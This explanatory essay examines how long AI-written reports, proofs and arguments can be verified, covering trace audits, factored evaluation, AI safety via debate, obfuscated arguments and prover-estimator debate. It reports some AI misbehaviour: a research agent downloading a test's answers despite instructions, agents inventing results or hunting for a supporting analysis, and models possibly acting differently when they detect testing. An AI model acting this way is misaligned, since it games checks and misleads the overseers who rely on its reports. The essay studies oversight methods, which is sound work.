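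In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down with no external force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had checked it. The proof also depends on a numerical certificate, and Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that they had not yet released it.

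### Confirming a statement without reading the proof

In two other results from the autumn of 2026, people checked the formal statement and left the proof to the computer. The first concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved the theory mathematically sound, which is half of another Clay problem. A committee of five outside physicists convened by OpenAI examined whether the Lean formalisation matched the problem, and said on 10 November that it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee published about a million lines of code but not the 1,147-page prose proof, which its members "do not claim to fully understand".

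The second is the Riemann hypothesis, which places all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function on a single line. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean that he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, certified the statement and the proof the next day. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and separate proof checkers validated the proof. Hindustan Times said that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed the statement, but its report may have been published before the certification.

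James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99 percent certain that the proof was correct. Hales's referees were about as certain of his proof after four years of reading it. In Bassler's terms, the computer has checked every local step, but nobody, including Alpöge, has a global view of the proof. Alpöge wrote in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

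## What repeating an experiment does and does not verify

A proof checker tests the steps an author wrote down, while someone who repeats an experiment tests the result by a second route and may never read the author's text. Suppose a second analyst is given the census counts, the factory's closure date, and the question behind the town report, which is why the town lost its people. The analyst would probably start by plotting the population over time, and would see that 7,000 people had left four years before the factory closed. The analyst could therefore refute the forty-page report's conclusion without reading the report.

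Repeating an experiment verifies much less about the argument than about the result. If the second analyst had agreed with the report, the report's reasoning could still have been poor, as in the version of the story where the model guessed correctly. If the analyst disagrees, nobody knows yet which page contains the error. This may not matter to a reader who only wants to use the result, but it matters to one who wants to rely on the rest of the report.

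### Running the code again, analysing the data again, and collecting new data

Suppose the town report also contains a survey of 400 former residents, 62 percent of whom said they left because of the factory. An auditor could repeat this work in three ways. Researchers use the terms "reproduction" and "replication" for these inconsistently, so it is safer to state what the auditor keeps and what is done again.

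| What the auditor does | What stays the same | Errors this can expose | Errors this can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the code again | Data and code | Figures that the code never produced, or that the author copied wrongly | Mistakes in the code or the data |
| Analyses the data again | Data | Coding mistakes, and results that depend on one analytic choice | A biased sample or faulty measurements |
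| Collects new data | The question, and often the method | Chance results, biased samples and faulty measurements | An assumption that both studies share |

If the model's code dropped everyone who left before 1994, rerunning it will produce 62 percent again. A fresh analysis of the same answers would probably reveal the missing people, but not that the model had taken all its names from a list of factory workers. A new survey based on school records might reveal that.

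New data also bring new random variation. Two honestly conducted surveys of 400 people each will often differ by several percentage points, and a gap of up to about 7 points is not unusual. A second survey that found 57 percent would therefore not count against the first.

### Why a failed test doesn't identify the fault

In 1906 the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. W. V. Quine extended the argument beyond physics in 1951, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine thesis. A hypothesis *H* predicts an observation *O* only with the help of other assumptions, *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, for instance that the instruments work and the records are accurate:

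(*H* ∧ *A*₁ ∧ … ∧ *A*ₙ) → *O*

If *O* doesn't occur, it follows that at least one of these statements is false. Logic alone doesn't say which.

In 2011 the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos, very light particles, arriving in Italy from Switzerland about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Few physicists concluded that relativity was wrong. The team repeated the measurement with shorter pulses of particles and got the same answer. The main cause of the early arrival times turned out to be a badly connected fibre-optic cable in the timing system. Both measurements used that system, so repeating the experiment did not test whether the timing was accurate.

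A large reproduction project shows how many assumptions can fail in ordinary data analysis. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reads a published cancer study, writes its own code, and tries to reproduce the study's results from SEER, a registry of American cancer cases. They tested it on 2,190 claims from 20 papers, counting a number as reproduced if it came within 5 percent of the published one. The agent reproduced 77.4 percent of the claims, came close on another 3.5 percent, and failed on 420. They then looked for the cause of each failure.

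| Cause | Claims |
|---|---|
| Data unavailable, or revised since publication | 251 |
| Agent's own errors | 48 |
| Paper didn't specify the analysis fully | 47 |
| Original software unavailable | 28 |
| Cause not found | 26 |
| Suspected errors in extracting or grading the claim | 20 |

The most common identified cause of failure was missing data. For example, a 2022 release of the registry dropped Detroit, so nobody can rebuild some older patient groups from current releases. No failure was traced to a wrong result in a published paper, although wrong results could explain some of the 26 failures that remain unexplained. It would therefore have been misleading to report that a fifth of cancer findings failed to reproduce.

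An auditor can narrow down the fault by testing the assumptions separately, as the physicists did when they inspected the cable. But the auditor has to know what the assumptions are, which in a long report usually means reading at least the methods section.

### Kosmos and its three kinds of statement

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal, works for up to 12 hours, and writes reports in which every statement cites either code or a publication. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers, far more than a reader could retrace. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, therefore asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports independently, by reproducing each one with their own analysis or finding support for it in the literature. The scientists did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited.

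| Kind of statement | Accurate | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5 |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9 |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4 |

The paper gives only the percentages and the total of 102. The other counts are the ones that fit them.

Interpretations were the least accurate statements, at 58 percent, and an argument's conclusion usually depends on them. Some of their errors may come from the statements they rest on. If an interpretation rests on one statement about data and one about the literature, and errors are independent, both are right 0.855 × 0.821 = 70 percent of the time. Faulty inference could explain the gap between 70 and 58 percent, but so could chance, because there were only 19 interpretations. Their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34 to 80 percent.

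One run shows how an interpretation can go wrong even when the numbers are right. Kosmos analysed measurements from the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled in a way that protected them from injury. For the 15 chemicals that changed most, its estimates almost exactly matched those of the scientists who had collected the data. Kosmos concluded that the brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, instead of making new ones. But that conclusion depends on how fast the brains were making nucleotides, and the data recorded only how much of each chemical was present at one moment. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't show whether this conclusion is right. Anyone who ran the code again would get the same numbers and could easily repeat the mistake.

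The overall figure of 79.4 percent comes from the system's developers, who chose the three reports as representative. Kosmos dates from 2025, so newer systems may do better. An interpretation adds a step to the statements it combines, so the order of the results is less surprising than their size.

### How much a conclusion depends on the analyst

Two analysts can disagree even when the data are sound and nobody makes a mistake. In a 2018 study, 29 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a significant effect and nine did not. The teams had made different analytical choices, such as which other player characteristics to adjust for.

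Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated this exercise with AI agents in place of the teams, using the referee data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys. All agents working on a dataset received the same hypothesis and had to estimate the same quantity, so they couldn't disagree merely because they measured different things. Four models carried out 4,946 analyses. One of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also audited the record of each run under separate instructions. It rejected runs with clear faults, such as invented results, leaving 3,303.

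The remaining analyses still disagreed. Those of the election data tested whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. Some acceptable analyses found a positive effect and others a negative one, depending on choices such as the type of regression and whether to pool different election years.

The agents' instructions also affected the results. The researchers told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to try many analyses until one supported it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. These gaps overstate the effect of defensible choices, because the second group was searching for a supporting result. Screening rejected 57 percent of that group's runs but evidently accepted some that had searched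 this way. The results differed only modestly between agents told only that the hypothesis was plausible and those told only that it was implausible.

Agreement between one report and one reanalysis is therefore weak evidence when someone could have chosen which reanalysis to publish. Suppose 30 percent of the defensible analyses support a hypothesis. Someone who runs ten independent analyses has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97 percent chance of finding at least one that does. Each analysis can pass an audit by itself, but the fault is in publishing one and hiding the other nine. Bertran and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis also report the whole range of results and the prompts used.

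The cancer studies were much less sensitive. Liu and colleagues took the 579 findings whose claims the agent had fully reproduced and had a program look for defensible alternatives to the choices behind them. The program reran the analysis with one choice changed at a time, and reported a major effect on the conclusion for 55 findings (9.5 percent). Experts reviewed ten of these reports. They found that in nine, the program had not shown that a defensible alternative made an important difference, and that the tenth needed further review.

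The two results are compatible. Many of the cancer findings are simple quantities, such as the average age at diagnosis, and calculating these involves fewer choices than estimating the effect of television news on political beliefs. The cancer project also tested only findings that had already reproduced, and changing one choice at a time would not reveal that a conclusion depends on two choices together. An auditor can reasonably worry less about a report's counts and averages than about its causal estimates.

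### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Repeating an analysis can show that a reported number is wrong, but not where the author got it. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) looked into this for papers that AI agents had written for a benchmark in which nine agents each tried 15 open problems in science. A model acting as judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity, and many readers would take the failures as evidence that the agents made things up.

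The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand, looking for each one in the agent's saved files. They found that 45 were settings or extraction errors, 158 had the right source and 53 did not. But 47 of those 53 appeared in the files as values of something else. One paper reported 1.57 as a measure of the extra operations in a quantum circuit, but the 1.57 in the files was the number of seconds a step had taken. Other papers reported a standard deviation as an average, or the baseline's score as the new method's. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 81 percent of unsupported numbers were mislabelled in this way. The six numbers missing from the files weren't necessarily invented, since an agent may have computed them without saving them.

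An obvious automatic check is to search the agent's files for each reported number. This accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares words. It takes the words around the number in the paper, *C*, and the words around the matching number in the files, *E*, and computes

*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

The vertical bars mean the number of words in a set. If the sentence has six relevant words, the file entry has four, and they share three, the score is 3/(√7 × √6) ≈ 0.46. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12. It then repeats the search with ten slightly altered numbers and certifies the original only if it scores higher than all of them. For example, it certified a value of 0.8749 for "half-chain entropy" because the files contained 0.87487 under that name and none of the altered numbers had as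 good a match.

The checker certified 85 numbers, and 78 of them had the right source according to the human labels. But it certified only about a third of the numbers it should have, and most of those it left uncertified were also properly sourced. An auditor should therefore look further into uncertified numbers. Claude Opus 5.5, which received the same evidence as the human labellers, recognised almost all the properly sourced numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. On claims the researchers hadn't used for tuning, the two methods agreed on 52 numbers, and 51 of those were right.

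Members of the research team did the labelling and the sample was small, so the 81 percent figure may not apply to other agents or subjects. The checker also verifies only where a number came from, so a correctly copied number from a badly designed experiment will pass.

### Auditing from the trace

A *trace* is the record of what an AI agent did while producing a text, including code, tool calls and outputs. An auditor with a trace can find the code and output behind a claim in the report and test whether they support the claim as worded. Unlike repeating the work, this examines what the agent actually did.

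Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, divide this test into three links: the published work that the agent cites must support its idea, the code must implement that idea, and the experiment must support the conclusion, including its scope and certainty. In one of their runs, an agent set out to add a correction to an existing traffic forecasting model, but its first program replaced the model altogether. Anyone who reran that program would have got the same score and could have credited it to a correction that nobody had tested. Comparing the plan with the code exposed the problem, and later versions restored the original model.

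The researchers audited claims by their own system, XCIENTIST, and by three other systems. An automatic auditor labelled each link as supported, mismatched or impossible to verify from the records.

| | XCIENTIST | Three other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Links audited | 362 | 344 |
| Confirmed mismatches | 3 | 14 |
| Impossible to verify | 26 | 172 |

XCIENTIST's main advantage was that its records were easier to check. When a stronger model with web access rechecked the 198 links that the auditor couldn't verify, it found support for 135, evidence of a mismatch for 35, and no answer for 28. Most of the unverified links therefore reflected gaps in the records, but they also included more mismatches than the first audit had found. The labels were also fairly uncertain, since people who reviewed 20 of them with access to further evidence kept 14. Wang and colleagues assessed each system on its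 own claims, so the table doesn't show how the systems would have done on the same research.

DiscoveryAgent, a research system developed mainly at Stanford, saves a checkpoint after every step. A separate *audit agent* can then search the checkpoints and answer questions about them. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested how much the checkpoints help the auditor find false claims. They took 50 claims from a report on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better, repeating this with five different selections. They scored the auditor by F1, which combines the share of flagged claims that were false with the share of false claims that it flagged. The auditor scored 0.965 with the checkpoints, while the same model scored 0.268 with only the report.

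The second score, 0.268, is lower than the 0.67 that flagging all 50 claims would have earned, probably because most of the altered claims looked plausible and the auditor flagged very few. If everything it flagged was false, it found about four of the 25 altered claims. Careful reading can't recover a number that someone has changed consistently, and reviewers who see only the text, discussed later, have the same limitation.

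A trace helps less when it is badly organised. The researchers ran the same test on traces from Kosmos and an ordinary coding agent, and the auditors did worse on both. In the coding agent's report, the researchers had removed a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose and evaluate its model. All three auditors missed this because the evidence was spread over several experiments. As with the omitted drug trials, the report contained no sentence that would have led them to check.

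In a second test, eight people had an hour each to find errors that the researchers had inserted into a paper about proteins. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent.

| Average per person | Paper and code | With trace and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The four people without the audit agent found one inserted error between them. Having the code evidently didn't help much with only an hour to read it. But in a group of only four, one unusually good reviewer could change the average a lot. The test also favoured the trace, because the inserted errors contradicted the code or the logs, so the correct answer was always somewhere in the record. Some of the other problems people reported may have been real faults that the researchers hadn't planted.

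Queen and colleagues also describe faults that nobody planted. An audit agent discovered that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the answers to the protein test, despite instructions not to, and identified when it did so. The researchers returned to an earlier checkpoint, blocked the download, and continued from there. Running the original code again would have reproduced the inflated score. In a study of immune cells, an audit showed that the system had treated genes as related because their names began with the same letters. The code had run correctly, but a biologist had to recognise that the grouping made no sense.

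The trace of the town report would show that the model looked up the closure date and the census, so all 200 claims would have sound links to their sources. The auditor also needs to test the link between the conclusion and whatever the model did to establish it. An auditor who searched the trace for a step comparing the closure date with the population counts would find none. That search is quick, but only if the auditor has thought to ask whether the order of events matters.

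### Events that nobody can repeat

Nobody can rerun the 1990s with the town's factory open. An auditor can still reanalyse the same records, which is roughly what Evans's team did with Irving's documents. New evidence may also turn up, such as the company's payroll. Studying other towns that lost a factory would test the warrant that people leave when a main employer goes. But even if people left nine out of ten of those towns after the closure, this town could be an exception.

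Some safety decisions can't be tried out either, because a failure would do the harm the decision is meant to prevent. A developer can't find out whether a model would sabotage a power grid by giving it control of one. The developer can run smaller tests in a simulation, but successful and failed tests alike depend on further assumptions, for instance that the model behaves the same way when it can tell it is being tested.

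Ruling out rare failures also takes many tests. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand trials without a failure would still leave room for a failure rate of about three in a thousand. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials, all of them resembling real use. If every trial shares one mistaken assumption about real use, adding more trials won't reveal it. (How to combine results that share assumptions is a problem for safety cases, discussed later.) The decision-maker has to rely on an argument that the test results apply to the situation nobody could test, and someone has to check that argument by means other than more trials.

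## Judging an argument one step at a time

An argument about a situation nobody can test may also be too long for one person to check. *Factored evaluation* divides the work among several people. Someone first arranges the argument as a *claim tree*, with the conclusion (the root claim) at the top, its supporting subclaims beneath it, and the evidence for each subclaim at the bottom. Each judge then sees one step of the tree, which consists of a claim and the subclaims or evidence directly below it, and estimates how likely the claim is to be true given that support. The conclusion passes only if every step passes.

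Unlike the programs that check atomic claims, this method also tests whether the claims support the conclusion. Suppose a tree for the town report has three subclaims: the factory was the town's main employer, it closed in March 1994, and the town lost 8,000 of its 12,000 residents. Three judges compare these with quotes from the report and pass them. A fourth judge sees only the three subclaims and decides whether the closure probably emptied the town, assuming they are all true. A careful judge will notice that nothing shows when the residents left, though a judge in a hurry may well miss this and say yes.

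As with the blueprint described earlier, somebody would have to add the missing subclaim that most residents left after March 1994. The judge of that subclaim would then see the closure date beside the census table and reject the subclaim.

### Ought's experiment with film reviews

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the research organisation Ought tested whether judges who each see one step can tell true claims about a text from false ones. For each trial, an expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a root claim about it that they considered either at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. One root claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a tree of steps to support the claim, even if it was false. Another expert who had read the review added quotes that undermined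 those steps.

Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. Each tree had three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotes from the review. At depth 2, the trees had a layer of subclaims between the root claim and the quotes, and averaged 4.2 steps. At least four people judged each step, and Ought collected 2,722 judgments in all.

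Ought had to choose a percentile and a threshold to turn these judgments into verdicts. If four judges give a step 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 percent. The step passes if this number is above the threshold.

| Version of the tree | True claims passed | False claims passed | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
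| Depth 1 | 9 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Precision is the share of passed claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that passed, and accuracy is the share of verdicts that were right. (The counts behind the first two rows add up to 51 trees, the number Ought had before it set aside two with too few judgments.) At depth 2, a claim that passed was very likely to be true, but more than half of the true claims failed. A judge who rejected every claim would have had an accuracy of 0.51.

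These figures are optimistic, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. For each depth, it looked for the highest recall that kept precision above 80 percent. At depth 2 this meant using the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23 percent. With so few judges per step, the 1st percentile is close to the lowest single judgment, so one sceptical judge could reject a whole tree. Raising the threshold slightly made little difference, but settings with higher percentiles and thresholds did much worse:

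| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The settings matter so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step and usually gave even false claims more than 50 percent. So the experiment shows that stepwise judging can separate some true claims from false ones, but not how well the method would do on new trees. It also doesn't show that depth 2 is better than depth 1, because the difference was small even though some depth-2 judges had slightly more text.

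Recall would be even lower for longer arguments. If sound steps pass independently, a recall of 42 percent for trees with 4.2 steps means each sound step has an 81 percent chance of passing. At that rate, a sound argument with 20 steps would pass less than 2 percent of the time. An auditor could use a more lenient threshold, but then more false claims would pass.

### Missing evidence and scattered context

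Ought also examined individual mistakes, this time using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 percent. Nine false root claims passed, eight of them partly because judges didn't notice that a key piece of evidence was missing.

For example, one root claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. The reviewer was actually excited that the film's artistic treatment of history was spreading. None of the subclaims connected the excitement to the politics, but the judges didn't notice. The second expert couldn't point this out either, because Ought allowed only quotes as rebuttals, and the review contained no sentence about what the subclaims lacked. The fourth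 judge of the town report would face the same kind of gap.

In other cases the evidence existed but was too spread out to quote. One false root claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes described the characters as "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, and mentioned elsewhere that one of them had graduated from college. Ought describes such cases with probabilities. If *S* is the false claim, *q* the quote and *t* the full text, then

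P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

A review might have 5,000 characters, but a rebuttal could quote only 200 of them. If the relevant hints are spread throughout the review, no quote that short can replace the full text.

This also affected true claims. A reviewer can make clear that a film is good by describing its scenes for a paragraph, without praising it in any one sentence. Twelve true root claims failed, six of them at least partly because the evidence was indirect or ambiguous. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the twelve failures.

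Ought proposed building larger trees and letting rebuttals be claims with their own evidence. A rebutter could then write that nothing shows the reviewer liked the film's politics, or that several remarks show the activists are adults. Ought hadn't tested either change. Its texts were single-page reviews, and the relevant remarks can be much further apart in a forty-page report.

An auditor who knows what kind of fault to expect can use a rubric to tell the judge to look for it. In the benchmark of AI-written papers described earlier, a model judged each paper against separate criteria. Alfaqeeh and colleagues counted 2,376 verdicts on criteria for integrity, of which 469 were failures. Most failures were on criteria that required comparing the paper with the work behind it. Papers failed 52 percent of the checks on whether the code matched the description and 38 percent of the checks on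 whether numbers were traceable, but only about 1 percent of the checks for hard-coded values. A rubric for histories could similarly include a check that each supposed cause came before its effect. That check would have led a judge to the fault in the town report, even though it wasn't written with the town in mind.

### Letting an opponent choose the step

Factored evaluation needs a judge for every step. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method that could examine far fewer steps. Two models argue about an answer in front of a judge. In the recursive form, one model defends the answer by splitting it into subclaims, and the other chooses a subclaim to contest. The defender then splits that subclaim, and they continue until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to decide.

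In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give the example of a large change to a computer program. The opponent says that one function returns a wrong value. The defender traces the function step by step, and the opponent contests a step that uses a software library. When the defender cites the library's documentation, the opponent replies that the installed version behaves differently. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed, without reading the rest of the program.

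Suppose the defender splits every claim into five subclaims and the debate goes down four levels. The full tree has 5⁴ = 625 end points, but the judge examines only one path and decides one end point. If exactly one end point is false, a random path has a 1 in 625 chance of reaching it, while an opponent who knows where it is will reach it every time.

*AI Safety via Debate* supported the proposal with a theorem, which *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) summarises. Let *x* be a question, *y* the proposed answer, *c*₁ to *c*₂ₙ the debaters' alternating statements, and *v* a quick check that the judge can perform on them. The answer is correct exactly when

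∃*c*₁ ∀*c*₂ … ∃*c*₂ₙ₋₁ ∀*c*₂ₙ *v*(*x*, *y*, *c*₁, …, *c*₂ₙ) = true

In words, the defender can open with a statement that leaves it a good next statement whatever the opponent replies, and so on until the check succeeds. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate can solve exactly the problems in the class PSPACE. A computer can solve these with a moderate amount of memory but may need an astronomical amount of time. The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent can always work out which subclaim is false.

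*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people acted as debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make only true claims that were misleading together, which left the opponent with no false claim to contest. The researchers therefore added a question to each round, asking which answer that round's statements favour. Someone debating the town report could choose this question and argue about the order of events.

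Methods that split a text before any debate lack this option. *MAD-Fact* (2025) extracts the atomic claims from a long answer and has a jury of models debate each one separately. The jury might debate the closure date and the census counts, but it would debate whether the closure caused the loss of residents only if the extractor had listed that as a claim.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for another trick, the *obfuscated argument*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

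The simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick mathematical test can prove that such a number has smaller factors without finding any of them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the possible factors into five ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these subclaims is false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false one could factor the number, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. So the opponent has to guess, and the debater splits the chosen range into five again. After four levels, the judge will almost certainly examine a range that contains no factor.

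Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest argument, a proof that the test works, looks so different from a search through ranges. But they could construct similar arguments for every physics question they were studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. A debater starts with an answer and chooses a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and implies the answer, then does the same for the subclaim. The debater doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

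The honest arguments for these questions were also long, with many steps that had to hold. Two trees already had about 30 claims each before the researchers had drawn half of either tree. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to favour the honest debater at the end points. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, one debater says a flaw is unlikely, the other says there must be one somewhere, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct.

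Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust such an argument only if random checking would have found its flaw. It must be either small enough to search or robust enough that the conclusion is wrong only when many steps are. They presented examples and didn't measure how often judges were fooled, so we don't know how common the problem would be in ordinary model-written reports. A model could produce a flawed argument like this without intending to deceive, since training that rewards plausible subclaims could lead it to use roughly the same procedure.

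### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues released a protocol for this problem in 2025 and corrected it in 2026. The opponent only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw. They call the defender Alice, or the prover, and the opponent Bob, or the estimator.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
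2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the original question. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
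5. Alice chooses a subclaim to debate next, and Bob's probability for that subclaim takes the place of his earlier one.
6. After the last split, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. Alice gains or loses the difference between the judge's verdict and Bob's probability.

Suppose Bob gives the original answer a probability of 0.3, Alice says this is too low, and his probabilities for the subclaims imply 0.7. Alice then gains an average of 0.4 times that round's stake. The stakes grow each round, so an honest Alice who exposes Bob late in the debate can recover any earlier losses. Alice also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger when Bob's first probability agrees with her answer.

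The earlier tree with 625 end points shows how Bob can handle an obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice's conclusion is false because exactly one end point is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the conclusion a probability of zero. He gives each of the first five subclaims a 20 percent chance of being the false one, and this chance falls to 4, 0.8 and 0.16 percent over the next three levels. He therefore gives each end point a 99.84 percent probability of being true. If Alice says this is too low, she gains 0.0016 if the judge finds the end point true and loses 0.9984 if it is the false one. She can expect 624 small gains for every large loss, and 624 × 0.0016 = 0.9984, so she gains nothing on average and Bob wins without locating the flaw.

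The main guarantee has two parts. Let *d* be the number of levels and *ρ* a measure of how sensitive the argument is to small errors. If Alice answers honestly, knows the correct answer to every subclaim, and splits the question in a sufficiently stable way, her expected payoff is at least

1/*ρ*^(*d*+1)

whatever Bob does. If Alice uses any other strategy, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computing power than she does and who keeps her average payoff to at most

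P(Alice's answer is correct)/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*

where *η* is an error that Bob can reduce with more computation. If Alice is wrong about a tenth of the questions, she will therefore earn about a tenth less than an honest Alice. Training that maximises her payoff should lead her to answer correctly.

This guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the verdict on any particular report may still be wrong. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him using the correct answers, so developers would have to train a good Bob some other way. The computation Bob's strategy requires also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 32,768 with five subclaims and more than a quintillion with 20, so Alice has to split each claim into only a few subclaims.

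### Which arguments are stable

An argument is stable if small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. Let *z* be the correct answers to the subclaims, *z*′ a set of answers that may contain errors, and *M* the rule that turns the answers into a verdict. The split is *ρ*-stable if, for every *ε* above zero,

P(*z*′ᵢ ≠ *z*ᵢ) ≤ *ε* for every subclaim *i* implies P(*M*(*z*′) ≠ *M*(*z*)) ≤ *ρε*

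If each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the probability that the verdict changes must be at most *ρ* times *ε*, even if the errors occur together in the most damaging way.

| How the conclusion depends on the subclaims | *ρ* |
|---|---|
| It needs more than half of 90 studies, and 60 support it | 4 |
| It needs more than half of 99 studies, and 50 support it | 50 |
| It needs all five subclaims | 5 |
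| It needs all 200 subclaims | 200 |

In the first row, at least 15 of the 60 supporting studies would have to be wrong to change the verdict. If 15 studies chosen at random are wrong, the verdict is certain to change and each study has a 25 percent chance of being among them, so *ρ* is 1/0.25 = 4. In the second row, one wrong study out of 50 is enough. If that study is chosen at random, each has a 2 percent chance of being the wrong one, so *ρ* is 1/0.02 = 50.

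Mathematical proofs usually fail the stability condition, because one wrong line can invalidate a proof thousands of lines long. Historical explanations with a long chain of causes usually fail it too, as do safety arguments that need every one of many safeguards to work. An honest Alice who can't find a more stable way to make such an argument will lose even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one. They suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for those supported by many pieces of imperfect evidence.

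Instability comes from having many critical steps, any of which could contain the only mistake. A single critical step doesn't cause it, because if the conclusion depends on one subclaim alone, *ρ* is 1 and everyone knows which subclaim to check.

The guarantee for an honest Alice has two other conditions that real arguments often fail to satisfy. She must know the correct answer to every subclaim, but perhaps nobody knows why a particular family left the town. The rule *M* must also give the right verdict whenever the subclaims are correct. The town report fails here, since all its claims are true and its conclusion is false. The protocol would be useful for that report only if someone first noticed that the list of subclaims was incomplete. (Pieces of evidence that share a source can also fail together, a problem for the next section.)

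The main theorem of the protocol's 2025 preprint contained an error that came from a single definition. The preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, while the corrected version uses the overall probability of an error in each subclaim. Three researchers found and fixed the mistake, and they are now among the paper's authors.

### How few steps a judge can check

Four of the same researchers have since designed a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice lists her subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates *ρ* from the list and the rule, and Alice loses at once if *ρ* is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob chooses a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the verdict. They repeat this for *d* levels, and a human judge decides the last claim.

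If Alice's answer is wrong, Bob has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of choosing a false claim at each level, and so at least a 1/*ρ^d* chance of ending on one after *d* levels. Suppose Alice splits each claim into 99 subclaims, says that 66 are true, and needs a majority to be true. Then *ρ* is slightly below 4, and with four levels Bob has at least a 1 in 256 chance of catching her. About 765 debates would give him a 95 percent chance of catching her at least once, while the full tree has about 96 million end points. Bob doesn't need to know where the flaw is, and the guarantee applies to each question separately.

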